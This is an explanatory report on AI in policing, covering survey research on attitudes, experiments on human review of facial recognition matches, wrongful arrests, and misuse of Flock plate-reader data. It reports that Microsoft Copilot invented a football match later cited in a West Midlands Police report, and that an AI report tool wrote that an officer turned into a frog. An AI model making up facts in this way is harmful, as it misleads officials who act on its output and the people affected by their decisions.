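### Automating police work, before and after 2025

*Public attitudes towards the use of automatic facial recognition technology* (Ritchie, Cartledge and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of more than 3,000 people in the UK, Australia and the United States, conducted between December 2019 and January 2020. About 88% agreed with police using facial recognition in criminal investigations, but only 37% agreed with using it to "automate police work".

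It isn't clear what those who disagreed were rejecting. Before the survey, the researchers held focus groups with 58 people in the UK, Australia and China, and every group mentioned automation as a benefit because it could save officers from searching through hours of video. Survey respondents may have imagined something else, such as software choosing whom to arrest. The focus groups did want limits on using a machine's result by itself, and they accepted facial recognition in court only alongside other evidence.

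All these studies collected their answers before ChatGPT made conversational AI familiar to the public in late 2022, so attitudes may have changed. More recent research suggests the general pattern has lasted. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, reports that people are more sceptical when they see AI as replacing human judgement or threatening civil liberties.

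The closest recent test of human control concerns courts. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, asked 7,651 participants to judge decisions about bail, sentencing and arbitration. People rated an algorithm as less fair than a human judge, but the gap disappeared when a judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the judge barely examined the case. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which token human review makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. In the earlier policing experiment, however, people rated close human involvement as fairer than light involvement.

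In *AI Eyes on the Road*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 601 people in China, Europe and the United States about traffic cameras monitored by human operators and traffic cameras whose footage AI analyses before officers act. On a seven-point scale, acceptance fell from 4.9 to 4.0 among Europeans and from 4.9 to 3.7 among Americans when AI did the analysis. Among Chinese respondents it stayed at about 5.0. Europeans and Americans also thought the AI system was less capable and more likely to misuse or leak data, so they may have objected to those problems rather than to the loss of a human operator.

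Neither of these studies repeats Hobson and colleagues' comparison. *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government* (Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) doesn't repeat it either. Its policing experiment, with 4,200 people, varied which agency used AI and whether the AI targeted the public or looked for misconduct by officers. The British finding that people accept an algorithm more readily for a search than for a patrol therefore still rests mainly on one experiment from 2020.

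### When people trust a machine more than an officer

An officer who can show mercy can also show it selectively, so a machine that applies the same rule to everyone may be the safer choice for people who expect prejudice. *Does Black and Blue Matter?* (Alston and Owens, 2023) cites a Gallup poll taken after George Floyd's murder, in which 56% of White Americans but only 18% of Black Americans felt very confident that local police would treat them with respect and courtesy. In the paper's own driving experiment, Black participants expected a higher chance of a speeding ticket than White participants did at all but the fastest speeds.

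Miller and Keiser (2021), in *Representative Bureaucracy and Attitudes Toward Automated Decision Making*, tested whether such expectations make people prefer machines. According to Université Laval's French summary, *Bureaucratie représentative et attitudes envers la prise de décision automatisée*, 116 Black and 278 White Americans took part in December 2019. They read an invented news story about a council choosing between a police officer and a red-light camera for a problem junction, with a photograph of either two Black officers or two White officers. Among Black respondents, 59% of those who saw White officers preferred the camera, compared with 43% of those who saw Black officers. The photograph made no significant difference to White respondents' preferences.

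This is direct evidence that people's views of a machine depend on which humans it would replace, though with only 116 Black respondents the size of the effect is uncertain. It is weaker evidence that people trust a machine's judgement, because a camera also spares drivers an encounter with police. Of the Black respondents who saw White officers, 36% ranked the chance of a search among the two most important factors in fair policing, compared with 16% of those who saw Black officers. Live facial recognition, by contrast, leads to encounters, because an alert sends an officer towards someone.

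A larger experiment had a similar result. Rutgers' *Support for Traffic Cameras Increases if Used as a Tool* describes how researchers asked 1,468 American adults about cameras, policing and racial profiling. Support for cameras rose when researchers presented cameras as a way to limit contact with police. It was 83% among people who disapproved of racial profiling and 61% among the few who strongly approved of it.

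The argument for consistency also applies to courts. *Bias in adjudication and the promise of AI* describes the view that people may lose little by handing decisions to a machine, because human judgement is biased and the human mind, like a machine, is hard to inspect. The article replies that people may still see the procedure as less fair. Another objection is practical: a machine can apply one rule to everyone and still treat groups unequally. In *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, a study of Chicago, Sutton and Tilahun warn that where a city puts its cameras and how it sets its fines can reinforce racial and economic inequality.

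Race alone doesn't predict whether people prefer a police officer or AI to make decisions, and a person can distrust both. Kreps and colleagues found no significant racial differences in support for AI or trust in it. In the court experiments by Chen and colleagues, giving a judge the final say closed the fairness gap completely for White and conservative participants but only partly for Black liberals, who remained wary of the algorithm.

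### Five kinds of human control

CENTRIC found a gap in trust between AI that supports decisions and AI that makes them autonomously. But survey questions about whether AI should "make its own decisions", like the one behind this finding, don't specify what the human should do instead. People could mean at least five things.

People could want a person to make each decision, using AI only as one source of information. This leaves the most room to consider individual circumstances and show mercy, and it resembles the procedure that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants thought fairest. It also takes the most work. If an officer always does a full analysis as well, the software may improve the decision but saves little time.

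People could be content for a person to approve the software's recommendations. An officer can then spare someone the software has flagged, but only if the officer has time to look at the case and real freedom to refuse. The court experiments suggest that many people would accept this arrangement without asking how careful the approval is.

Others may mainly want someone to be able to stop the system, as the Silver Commander can during a live facial recognition deployment. The power to stop it protects the public when a system malfunctions or police misuse it. That power does little to help a driver with a good excuse, because the system is working as intended when it issues her ticket.

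A right of appeal would let that driver explain herself to a person who can cancel the ticket, and the police could still automate the thousands of tickets that nobody disputes. But an appeal can't undo a search or a night in a cell, and it helps only people who know about it and have time to use it.

Finally, people may want someone to answer for the result. A chief constable can do this even when a system makes every decision by itself, by explaining its mistakes, paying compensation, and facing dismissal if the mistakes are serious enough. That would address the fear that police will blame the machine, even though no officer reviewed the case beforehand.

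## Does a human check prevent the machine's mistakes?

People who check a machine's results catch some of its mistakes but miss others, and they also reject some correct answers. In experiments, even untrained people rejected most of the wrong face matches produced by software. But in another experiment, many people who had judged correctly on their own switched to the software's wrong answer once they saw it. In the best-documented failures, several officials in turn could have questioned the result, but the error was discovered only when someone outside the force looked for other evidence.

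### What a careful reviewer can achieve

Suppose 100,000 people walk past a live facial recognition camera and 50 of them are on the watchlist. The system correctly flags 40 of those 50 (80%) and wrongly flags about 20 of the others (1 in 5,000). These figures are invented, but the false alert rate is close to the worst the National Physical Laboratory measured for the algorithm used in London and South Wales (1 in 6,000).

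In this example, one in three alerts identifies the wrong person, even though the system wrongly flags only 0.02% of passers-by. This happens because people who are not on the watchlist outnumber those who are by about 2,000 to 1.

| Reviewer | Wrongful stops | Correct stops | Watchlist members not stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every alert | 20 | 40 | 10 |
| Rejects 75% of false alerts and 10% of true ones | 5 | 36 | 14 |

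The careful reviewer prevents 15 wrongful stops but lets four wanted people go. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what the four are wanted for and on whether a stop means a short conversation or handcuffs. Neither reviewer can catch the ten people the system missed.

The same reviewer gets worse results when fewer wanted people walk past. If only five of the 100,000 were on the watchlist, the system would produce four correct alerts and still about 20 false ones. After careful review, police would make five wrongful stops and three or four correct ones.

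Real deployments can produce far fewer false alerts. At the rate the Metropolitan Police reported, scanning 100,000 passers-by would produce fewer than one. This is much better for the public, but it gives operators very little practice at spotting mistakes, and after a hundred correct alerts in a row they have learned that accepting them works.

### How well people spot a wrong match

*Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) tested 801 volunteers with no training in comparing faces. Each volunteer looked at 12 pairs of good-quality portraits. Nine pairs showed two different people whom a commercial algorithm would match at one of several security settings, and three showed the same person twice. The volunteers did not see the algorithm's answer, so the experiment measures how well people compare faces without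 automation bias.

Volunteers wrongly accepted 8.5% of the false matches at the loosest settings and 21% at the strictest. A strict threshold removes the obvious mistakes and leaves strangers who look alike to both people and software. Raising the threshold is still worthwhile, because the strictest settings in the experiment produced about a hundredth as many false matches as the loosest, which far outweighs the volunteers' poorer performance on the rest.

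The volunteers also accepted only 67% of the true matches. If officers performed like this in the invented example, they would make about four wrongful stops, slightly fewer than the careful reviewer, but only 27 correct ones. Officers may be less sceptical, though. The volunteers had nothing at stake, whereas an officer who has just received an alert knows that a wanted person may be walking away.

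Wrong acceptances varied nearly twofold among the four algorithms, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A police force that compares products only by accuracy could therefore buy one whose mistakes its staff are bad at catching.

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) studied what happens when people do see the machine's answer. They showed 129 US residents, recruited online, 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, saw the decision of a simulated facial recognition system, and then gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

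Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% with the system's help. They would have done better by copying the system every time, but they overruled some of its correct answers. They also accepted some of its wrong ones. People made both kinds of mistake in an earlier study, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024).

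Seeing the system's answer made participants less accurate on the six pairs it got wrong. Those who had only been guessing switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain. Participants also changed their minds more often when they had seen the faces for only two seconds. They accepted more of the system's errors in that condition, but it is unclear whether the shorter viewing time was the cause, because each person saw only two errors at each viewing time and the difference was not statistically significant.

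Warning people may not be enough to prevent this. Hua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants followed on-screen labels that the researchers had told them to ignore. Only 60% of the labels were correct.

These results don't show that police should remove the human and trust the software, for two reasons. First, overall accuracy counts a missed match and a false match as equally bad, while a wrongful arrest is usually worse than a missed chance to question someone. Second, participants could change the system's "different" to "same", but an officer reviewing live alerts sees only the matches that the software proposes. Even a poor reviewer therefore can't cause more wrongful stops than accepting every alert would. A poor reviewer could still do harm indirectly, if a force lowered its threshold or dropped other safeguards because it believed the review was working.

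### Do professionals do better?

Police searches of stored images usually return a list of similar faces, and someone has to choose from it. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) summarises earlier experiments on this task. In one, an older and weaker type of algorithm picked the eight most similar passport photographs from a collection of more than a million. Professional facial examiners then compared these with a face and were right about 70% of the time. In another, Australian government examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. They made more false identifications and found fewer true matches when the lists were longer.

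Police sometimes use much longer lists. Before Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Michigan State Police examiner looked at 243 candidates and picked Williams, whom the algorithm had ranked ninth. Everyone near the top of such a list resembles the suspect, because the software selects for resemblance. The larger the database, the more closely an innocent person on the list is likely to resemble the suspect.

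Experience alone doesn't solve the problem. Hua and colleagues cite research in which staff who compared faces for a living did no better than beginners, although highly trained facial examiners reliably did better. More time may not solve it either. The Australian examiners' faster judgements were more accurate, probably because easy comparisons take less time.

### Advice that fits an existing suspicion

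Reviewers comparing faces rarely have an opinion before seeing the pictures, but in much other police work, officers already have a view about what happened. In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested whether Dutch police officers would follow an AI system that contradicted them. The researchers compared automation bias with confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes.

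In 2021, 124 officers each read up to three stories, about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing, and gave 294 responses in total. A mock AI system predicted the offenders' escape route and recommended one of two locations for the officer to go to. The researchers knew from interviews which location officers would favour. In the robbery, for example, it was the one near the highway, because robbers usually flee in fast cars. The system recommended either the favoured location or the other one, with or without an explanation.

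| AI recommendation | Trust without explanation (1–7) | Trust with explanation (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fits officers' judgement | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Goes against officers' judgement | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the advice more when it fitted their own judgement, and the more they trusted it, the more likely they were to follow it. The researchers conclude that officers don't blindly trust AI but follow it when it confirms what they already thought. That conclusion is rather strong, because even advice that didn't fit their judgement scored above the midpoint of the scale, and the average gap was only about 0.4 points. One group that received confirming advice also trusted technology more in general than its comparison group. The researchers considered this difference too small to matter, but it may have been as large as the effect itself.

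Neither location was the correct answer, so the experiment can't show how often officers would catch a real error. It does suggest that they would miss errors they would have made themselves. An officer may overrule a machine that sends her to a place she thinks unlikely, but she has no reason to object if it sends her to the wrong place she would have chosen anyway. This could happen often, because software trained on police records can reproduce the habits of the officers who made them.

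The Dutch results seem to conflict with the face-matching experiments, in which people gave up their own correct answers. People may follow a machine when they are unsure and resist it when they have a firm view, which would explain both results. Selten and colleagues offer another explanation, that automation bias has appeared mainly in fields such as aviation, where people have long worked with highly reliable systems, so officers could become less critical as they get used to AI.

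Explaining the advice made no significant difference to officers' trust. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested explanations in text, pictures or both with retired police officers and members of the public using a predictive policing tool. The combination made the retired officers trust the tool more, but they didn't make better decisions.

### From a possible match to five months in jail

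Journalists have linked facial recognition to over a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States in recent years, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. ACLU's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, a list from the civil liberties group that sued Detroit police on behalf of Robert Williams, names people in cities including Reno, Phoenix, New York and Orlando. The list can show how human review fails but not how often, because it includes only cases that became public and nobody knows how many false matches American detectives have correctly discarded.

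Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in custody over bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. According to Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, police in West Fargo ran a photograph from a fake identity card through Clearview AI, a search tool with billions of photographs taken from the internet. The tool suggested a possible suspect who looked like Lipps. West Fargo police did not have enough evidence to charge anyone, but they shared the result with detectives in neighbouring Fargo, who were investigating similar frauds.

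The Fargo detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also sent surveillance photographs to North Dakota's intelligence centre, whose staff have training in facial recognition. Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said his department's leaders didn't know that West Fargo had its own system and would not have allowed detectives to rely on it.

Prosecutors then reviewed the case, and a judge signed an arrest warrant on 1 July 2025. US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint two weeks later while she was looking after four young children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She spent over three months in a Tennessee jail before her transfer to North Dakota. Her lawyer there found bank records showing that she had been in Tennessee during the crimes. The court dismissed the charges on 23 December, and she left custody the next day.

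Zibolski said detectives also took investigative steps that didn't involve AI, but it is unclear what those were. Lipps's lawyers say officers knew she lived in Tennessee, and the lawyers have seen no sign that anyone checked whether she had travelled to North Dakota. The wrong match may not fully explain how long she was detained. Fargo police say they can't tell whether she stayed in the Tennessee jail because of a probation violation or because she fought extradition. They also say nobody told them promptly that she was in custody, but her lawyers point to an email that informed North Dakota officials on the day of her arrest.

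Fargo police at first said they had used the right safeguards, Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News. A week later Zibolski admitted, "There were steps that we overlooked," and added that the case had still gone to prosecutors for review, according to KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026). He apologised for the damage to public trust but did not commit to apologising to Lipps, and he said the fraud investigation was still open. Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million in September 2026.

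The case went through detectives, prosecutors and a judge before the arrest, but the detectives relied on a check that had never happened, and the prosecutors and judge had to work from the detectives' case. Adding another reviewer would have done little unless that person had looked for new evidence.

A written rule can fail in the same way. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the cheque. In a lawsuit, he accuses the detective of relying solely on a facial recognition match, although department policy treated matches only as leads. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a federal judge ruled in November 2026 that the lawsuit could continue. The court has not yet decided whether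 the accusation is true.

### A football match that never took place

West Midlands Police made a different kind of mistake while planning for Aston Villa's match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham on 6 November 2025. The city council had convened a safety advisory group, in which police and other bodies advise on safety at an event. Police told the group about disorder in Amsterdam when Maccabi played there in 2024. On 16 October the group advised that no away fans should attend. After public criticism, its chair asked police for a written report so that the group could reconsider the question on 24 October.

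The report said that Maccabi's most recent UK match had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reports in his letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*, that one interviewee traced the claim to Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The interviewee called it a hallucination, the usual term for false information that a language model makes up.

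Several people could have caught the error. The officer in charge of tactics for the match prepared the report, and the most senior level of the force approved it. Some of its contents had not passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer responsible for intelligence did not help prepare it. The advisory group didn't challenge it either.

Even when Members of Parliament asked directly, they did not get the truth at first. The Home Affairs Committee's inquiry report, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), recounts that Chief Constable Craig Guildford blamed "social media scraping" on 1 December. On 6 January he said the force did not use AI and that the match had come from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter six days later. The committee accepted that he had not intended to mislead it, because nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out.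 It also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised.

The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report written eight days later. AI may still have had some earlier influence. The committee found that a police letter of 10 October contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of which came from an AI search.

Not every error came from software. The report said that Dutch police had deployed 5,000 officers, a figure Guildford later called a "professional assumption", but Dutch commanders told inspectors the number was 1,200. The report also said Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into a river, whereas Dutch police said a Maccabi supporter was thrown in. A claim similar to the report's had appeared in the letter of 10 October, so the river claim may have come from the AI search.

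Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force, since the force overstated how far the fans were to blame. The Dutch experiment suggested this danger. A chatbot's false claim is hardest to notice among other claims that support the same conclusion.

The advisory group also had little power to disagree. Cooke notes that police sent an unusually large and senior team to its meetings and argued so firmly that members had little or no choice but to accept a ban. The Home Affairs Committee concluded that such groups are not equipped to challenge the evidence they receive. Doubts about the claims grew after *The Sunday Times* asked the Dutch police about them. The force or the advisory group could have done the same before relying on the claims.

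In August 2026 the IOPC (2026), which investigates serious complaints against police in England and Wales, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member. It is examining an allegation that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It has not yet reached a conclusion about any of them.

### Mistakes in a drafted report

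A police report that AI drafts from body-camera audio is harder to check than a face match, because a single page can contain dozens of separate claims. Police Professional's *AI-powered policing is endangering public trust* (2026), an opinion article by two Canadian academics who want Canadian police to stop using AI, describes an example from Utah. An officer's camera picked up the sound of the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, and the AI-generated report stated that the officer had turned into a frog. A police administrator said the episode taught him the importance of correcting such reports.

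This error is amusing and easy to catch. If the film had been a crime drama, the software might have attributed a threat to someone in the room, and a tired officer might have accepted it. The officer who was there is the best person to correct the draft, but only while the memory is fresh. By the time of a trial, months or years later, the officer may rely on the report to remember what happened. Neither one anecdote nor a count of the errors that officers notice can show how often false details survive.

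### When review catches errors

Live facial recognition provides some evidence that human checks work. The Metropolitan Police reviewed its false alerts and found that none had led to an arrest, according to Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*. They add that recent events have called such reassurances into question. The force was also assessing itself, and it had only ten false alerts to review. Still, these errors might be easier to catch than the one that put Lipps in jail, because the officer immediately meets the person, who can answer questions and show identification before anything worse happens, whereas Lipps could do that only after her arrest.

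The new evidence has to be independent of the software. Bank records cleared Lipps, and an alibi cleared Osorio. A witness who picks the same face from a set of photographs adds much less, because the software chose that face for its resemblance to the offender. A department can stop an error without knowing that the match is wrong, by insisting on other evidence. West Fargo police had the same lead as Fargo police and decided that it didn't justify a charge.

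Reviewers also need to form their own opinion before they see the machine's answer. Hua and colleagues cite research in which combining separate human and machine judgements gave better results than either alone. In their own experiment, participants decided first, but many then abandoned a correct answer. A force could prevent this by recording the first judgement and sending any disagreement to a second person who hasn't seen either answer. There is usually time for this in an investigation, but often not on a crowded street.

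Officers must be free to reject a match without being punished. If a commander asks about every rejected alert but never about an accepted one, accepting is the safest choice for an officer. A wrongful stop harms a stranger, while the officer may have to explain why a wanted person got away.

Finally, a force needs a way to tell whether its reviewers are paying attention. On the day all 14 of Greater Manchester Police's alerts were correct, a reviewer who accepted every alert would have had the same record as a careful one. The more accurate the software becomes, the longer such a reviewer can go unnoticed. A force could find out sooner by testing reviewers with matches it knows to be false.

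## How can police AI expose confidential information?

In the best-documented cases, an officer with a valid login uses police AI to look someone up for personal reasons. Confidential information also gets out when agencies share it too widely, when suppliers' staff view it, when a company leaves a system unsecured or a hacker breaks in, and when someone enters case details into an outside chatbot. Sometimes police use information for a purpose other than the one they collected it for. Most of these problems are older than AI, but AI makes them worse because one person can learn in seconds what several officers once had to follow someone for days to learn.

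### What real-time crime centres add

A real-time crime centre is a room where police staff watch cameras and search records from across a city. Hundreds of American police departments have one, according to NPR's *Flock is catching flak* (2026). Many centres now run on AI software such as Fusus, from the police technology company Axon. Fusus combines data from licence-plate readers, body cameras, dashboard cameras, emergency calls, gunshot detectors and surveillance cameras, including cameras that private businesses choose to connect. Just over 100 agencies used it in 2024, and Axon says the number has more than doubled since.

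Suppose a woman secretly gives a detective information about a gang. Roadside cameras film her car, but without AI nobody has a reason to watch the hours of video. Image recognition turns the video into a list of plates, times and places that staff can search weeks later. A crime centre can then link her plate to other records, such as an emergency call from her address.

People can also use the software to infer facts that nobody recorded. Flock Safety, which has the most plate readers in service in the United States, offers tools that flag repeat visitors to an area and find vehicles often seen near each other, according to the University of Washington Center for Human Rights' *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025). If the woman's car keeps appearing near the detective's, anyone with access could guess that she is an informant. That person could work in another city, because one search can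 cover tens of thousands of cameras across the country.

Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, told NPR that surveillance used to require time, staff and money. These demands protected people even when no rule did, because police didn't have the resources to follow someone without a good reason.

### What police gain from shared data

Police value these systems for the same speed. Benjamin Weir, a police captain in Oklahoma City, told NPR that analysts could work with 40 separate systems, but that doing so would slow them down. In Greenville County, South Carolina, a sheriff's lieutenant said Fusus helped his department find a man who had shot an officer and fled, by combining city surveillance footage with licence-plate data.

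The larger claims come from suppliers. Flock told Axios for *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026) that it had aided about 1 million police investigations in the previous year and helped find about 10,000 missing people. In *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (2026), Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, writes that the technology assists in more than one million crimes solved each year. The two claims differ because an investigation can use a plate search without solving the crime.

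The individual successes are real, but neither figure shows how many of these cases police would have solved without the cameras. A detective may search for a plate after a witness has already cleared up the case. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to compare similar places with and without the cameras, or the same places before and after police installed them.

Langley also reports that when police search without a full plate number, over 90% of those searches happen within a week of the event. If so, most of the benefit comes from recent data, while older data mainly adds to what a dishonest user or a hacker can find. Flock cut its default storage period from 30 days to seven in August 2026, but existing customers keep their current periods.

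### Officers who look up people they know

Marci Bakely of Jefferson, Georgia, couldn't understand how her former boyfriend, Michael Steffman, always knew where she had been. Steffman was the police chief of a nearby town, and in 2024 he texted her that he had used Flock, a nationwide camera network. Search logs later showed about 600 searches for her licence plate and her teenage daughter's, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). State agents arrested him in November 2025 on charges that included stalking, and he died before a trial.

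The newspaper found at least 50 American officers whom authorities had charged or accused over unauthorised use of plate readers. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases. In 26, investigators or prosecutors said officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, former partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet.

More cases soon followed. In September 2026, *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers* (Parks, 2026) reported that the city's police chief thought the officers' conduct had "crossed into criminal" territory. By then, The Washington Post had counted at least 100 police employees facing charges or accusations, according to Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026).

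This rise doesn't necessarily mean that misuse was increasing. In April, Flock had introduced an optional tool that looks for suspicious searches, and agencies had begun to check their records. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) describes this happening in Georgia, where a department in Albany fired five officers after the tool flagged signs of misconduct.

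The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists 279 incidents involving automated licence-plate readers (ALPRs). This total includes camera errors and data that police kept for too long, so it isn't a count of officers who misused the system. The figure also warrants caution because the institute is a law firm that is suing two cities over their plate readers.

Since these officers have valid passwords, the main safeguard is the audit log, but they can enter false reasons for their searches. Morales reports in *Police officer arrested after tracking ex-girlfriend on Flock camera system* that a police officer in Shively, Kentucky, allegedly ran 2,048 searches for two vehicles belonging to his child's mother, 241 of them while she had a protection order against him. He recorded the searches as a drug investigation, although she was not the subject of one. The searches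 ran from January into May. Flock's AI tool flagged them only months after they ended, and police arrested him the next day.

Many officers give reasons for their searches that are too vague to check. A campaign group that obtained search logs from Joplin, Missouri, told The Washington Post that 85% of searches had a one-word justification and fewer than 3% had a link to a criminal case. In Norfolk, Virginia, three short entries ("cj", "stolen" and "inv") accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed, according to the Institute for Justice.

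A log can also record the wrong person. An Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's login to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. The people who check logs may also be misusing the system themselves. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating another officer's misuse of Flock, after a separate inquiry found that the detective had misused it too.

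The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few of the dozens of stalking cases it reviewed. Most were discovered after victims reported the officers. Journalists found others by looking for unusual patterns in published logs. However, publishing a log of the plates police searched could also reveal who is under investigation.

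Flock says that a small share of its 140,000 active users misuse its system. Langley told The Washington Post that misuse is inevitable and that the company's role is to help catch it afterwards. He had earlier told Forbes, "I don't think it's our job to police the police." An investor in the company called the number of cases "infinitesimally small" and credited Flock with exposing officers who would otherwise have escaped discipline. Shively's police chief asked the public not to judge an effective tool by one officer's decisions.

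The logs helped investigators prove many of these cases, but they do little for a victim if nobody reads them until she complains. In August 2026, Flock announced that it would require the detection tool and case codes for searches by the end of the year, and would automatically suspend users whose activity looked abnormal.

### The same misconduct without AI

Police officers misused databases long before they had plate readers. In Cumbria, England, an investigator searched police systems and gave two associates information about people's criminal records, according to the IOPC's *Cumbria investigator sentenced for sharing sensitive police information*. He also looked up the owner of a vehicle that had been in a collision with a friend's partner. The Independent Police Conduct Authority's *Officer convicted and sentenced to community service after unlawfully accessing Police database* (2026)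 describes a New Zealand officer who gave a friend details of the arrest of the friend's brother, then asked the friend to delete the messages. Both cases were ordinary data breaches with no reported role for AI.

The Flock cases combine an old kind of misconduct with information that AI produced. Typing in a plate number is an ordinary database search, but the database is this large only because software can read 20 billion plates a month from more than 120,000 cameras. An officer who misuses the plate network may learn where someone is now, rather than only about her past, as with criminal records.

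### How exposure grows with a network

In a hypothetical country with 200 police forces, each force authorises 500 people to search plate data, and 1 in 1,000 of them misuses the data each year. That is 100 of the country's 100,000 users. The invented figures below compare each force keeping its data to itself with all forces sharing it, for a driver who never leaves one force's area.

| | Separate systems | One shared network |
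|---|---|---|
| Authorised users in the country | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| People who misuse access in a year | 100 | 100 |
| Users who can look up this driver | 500 | 100,000 |
| People with access to her data who misuse the system in a year | 0.5 on average | 100 |

Sharing lets each officer who misuses the system find more people, though it doesn't increase the number of officers who misuse it. Most drivers will never interest these officers. Sharing matters most to someone who has moved across the country to get away from an officer, because leaving his force's area no longer hides her from him.

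The rate of misuse is unknown. The Washington Post had found 46 cases of Flock misuse by August 2026, or about 1 for every 3,000 of the 140,000 active users, but those cases span more than one year and include only people who were caught. Even a low rate can lead to a lot of surveillance. One Texas officer, now under indictment, allegedly ran over 10,000 searches on a former girlfriend and her acquaintances, according to the Institute for Justice.

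### Sharing between agencies

An agency that checks its own officers carefully can still lose control of its data to another agency. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights studied records from 31 law enforcement agencies in Washington state that used Flock. State law bars police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement, yet at least eight of the agencies switched on direct sharing with the US Border Patrol in 2025. Between May and August that year, the Border Patrol also searched the data of at least ten police departments that had not explicitly authorised it to do so.

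The researchers couldn't establish how the Border Patrol got into those ten systems. Flock may have given it access, or the departments may have turned on nationwide searching without realising that this included federal agencies. Either way, a local police chief could have believed that the data stayed with local and state police.

A third route is for a local officer to run the search for a federal colleague, who then needs no login. 404 Media, a technology news site, reported on more than 4,000 state and nationwide lookups that local and state police had made at the request of federal agencies, as favours to them, or with a possible immigration focus. The site's later report, *CBP Had Access to More than 80,000 Flock AI Cameras Nationwide*, found that Customs and Border Protection, the Border Patrol's parent agency, regularly searched cameras across the network. One police department said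 it hadn't known it was sharing data with the agency.

Flock admitted in August 2025 that some of its public statements had been inaccurate. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Langley (2025) explained that the company had no contract with the Department of Homeland Security but had run limited pilots with two of the department's agencies, partly to combat human trafficking. Flock paused those pilots and put federal users in a separate category so that local agencies could recognise them.

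Sharing data with immigration authorities is lawful in some places. State troopers in Texas and Florida willingly help them, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Flock cameras help lead ICE to illegal immigrants*. A Florida state police official told the newspaper that every search needs a valid reason and that officers use a case number. This addresses the worry that officers will search out of idle curiosity, but it doesn't help a driver in Washington state whose local police collected the data under stricter rules.

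Logs should have revealed the unexpected searches, but some agencies had never looked at them. When the University of Washington Center for Human Rights asked the city of Sedro-Woolley for its audit reports, the city replied that it had never run any. The reports also list what someone searched for but not what the search found, so an agency can't tell from them how much an outsider learned.

Flock has since tried to block some sharing automatically. Flock Safety says that in California, agencies can no longer share data with federal or out-of-state agencies, even by mistake, and a filter rejects searches that mention immigration or reproductive healthcare. Such a filter relies on users to enter their search reasons honestly. The ACLU reports that officers found they could get past an earlier filter by entering "investigation" or even "hehehe".

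### Information used for a new purpose

Secondary use of data can reveal private facts even when the officer is on duty and tells the truth about the search. On 9 May 2025, a user at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". According to the Institute for Justice, her abusive partner had prompted the search, which covered 83,000 cameras. Some were in Yakima and Prosser in Washington state, where abortion is legal. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights notes later reporting that the authorities had considered charging the woman.

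Police promoted plate readers to the public as a way to catch car thieves and find missing people. A check for officers stalking their partners would probably have missed this search, because it was official business. Only a limit on what police may use the data for could have stopped it.

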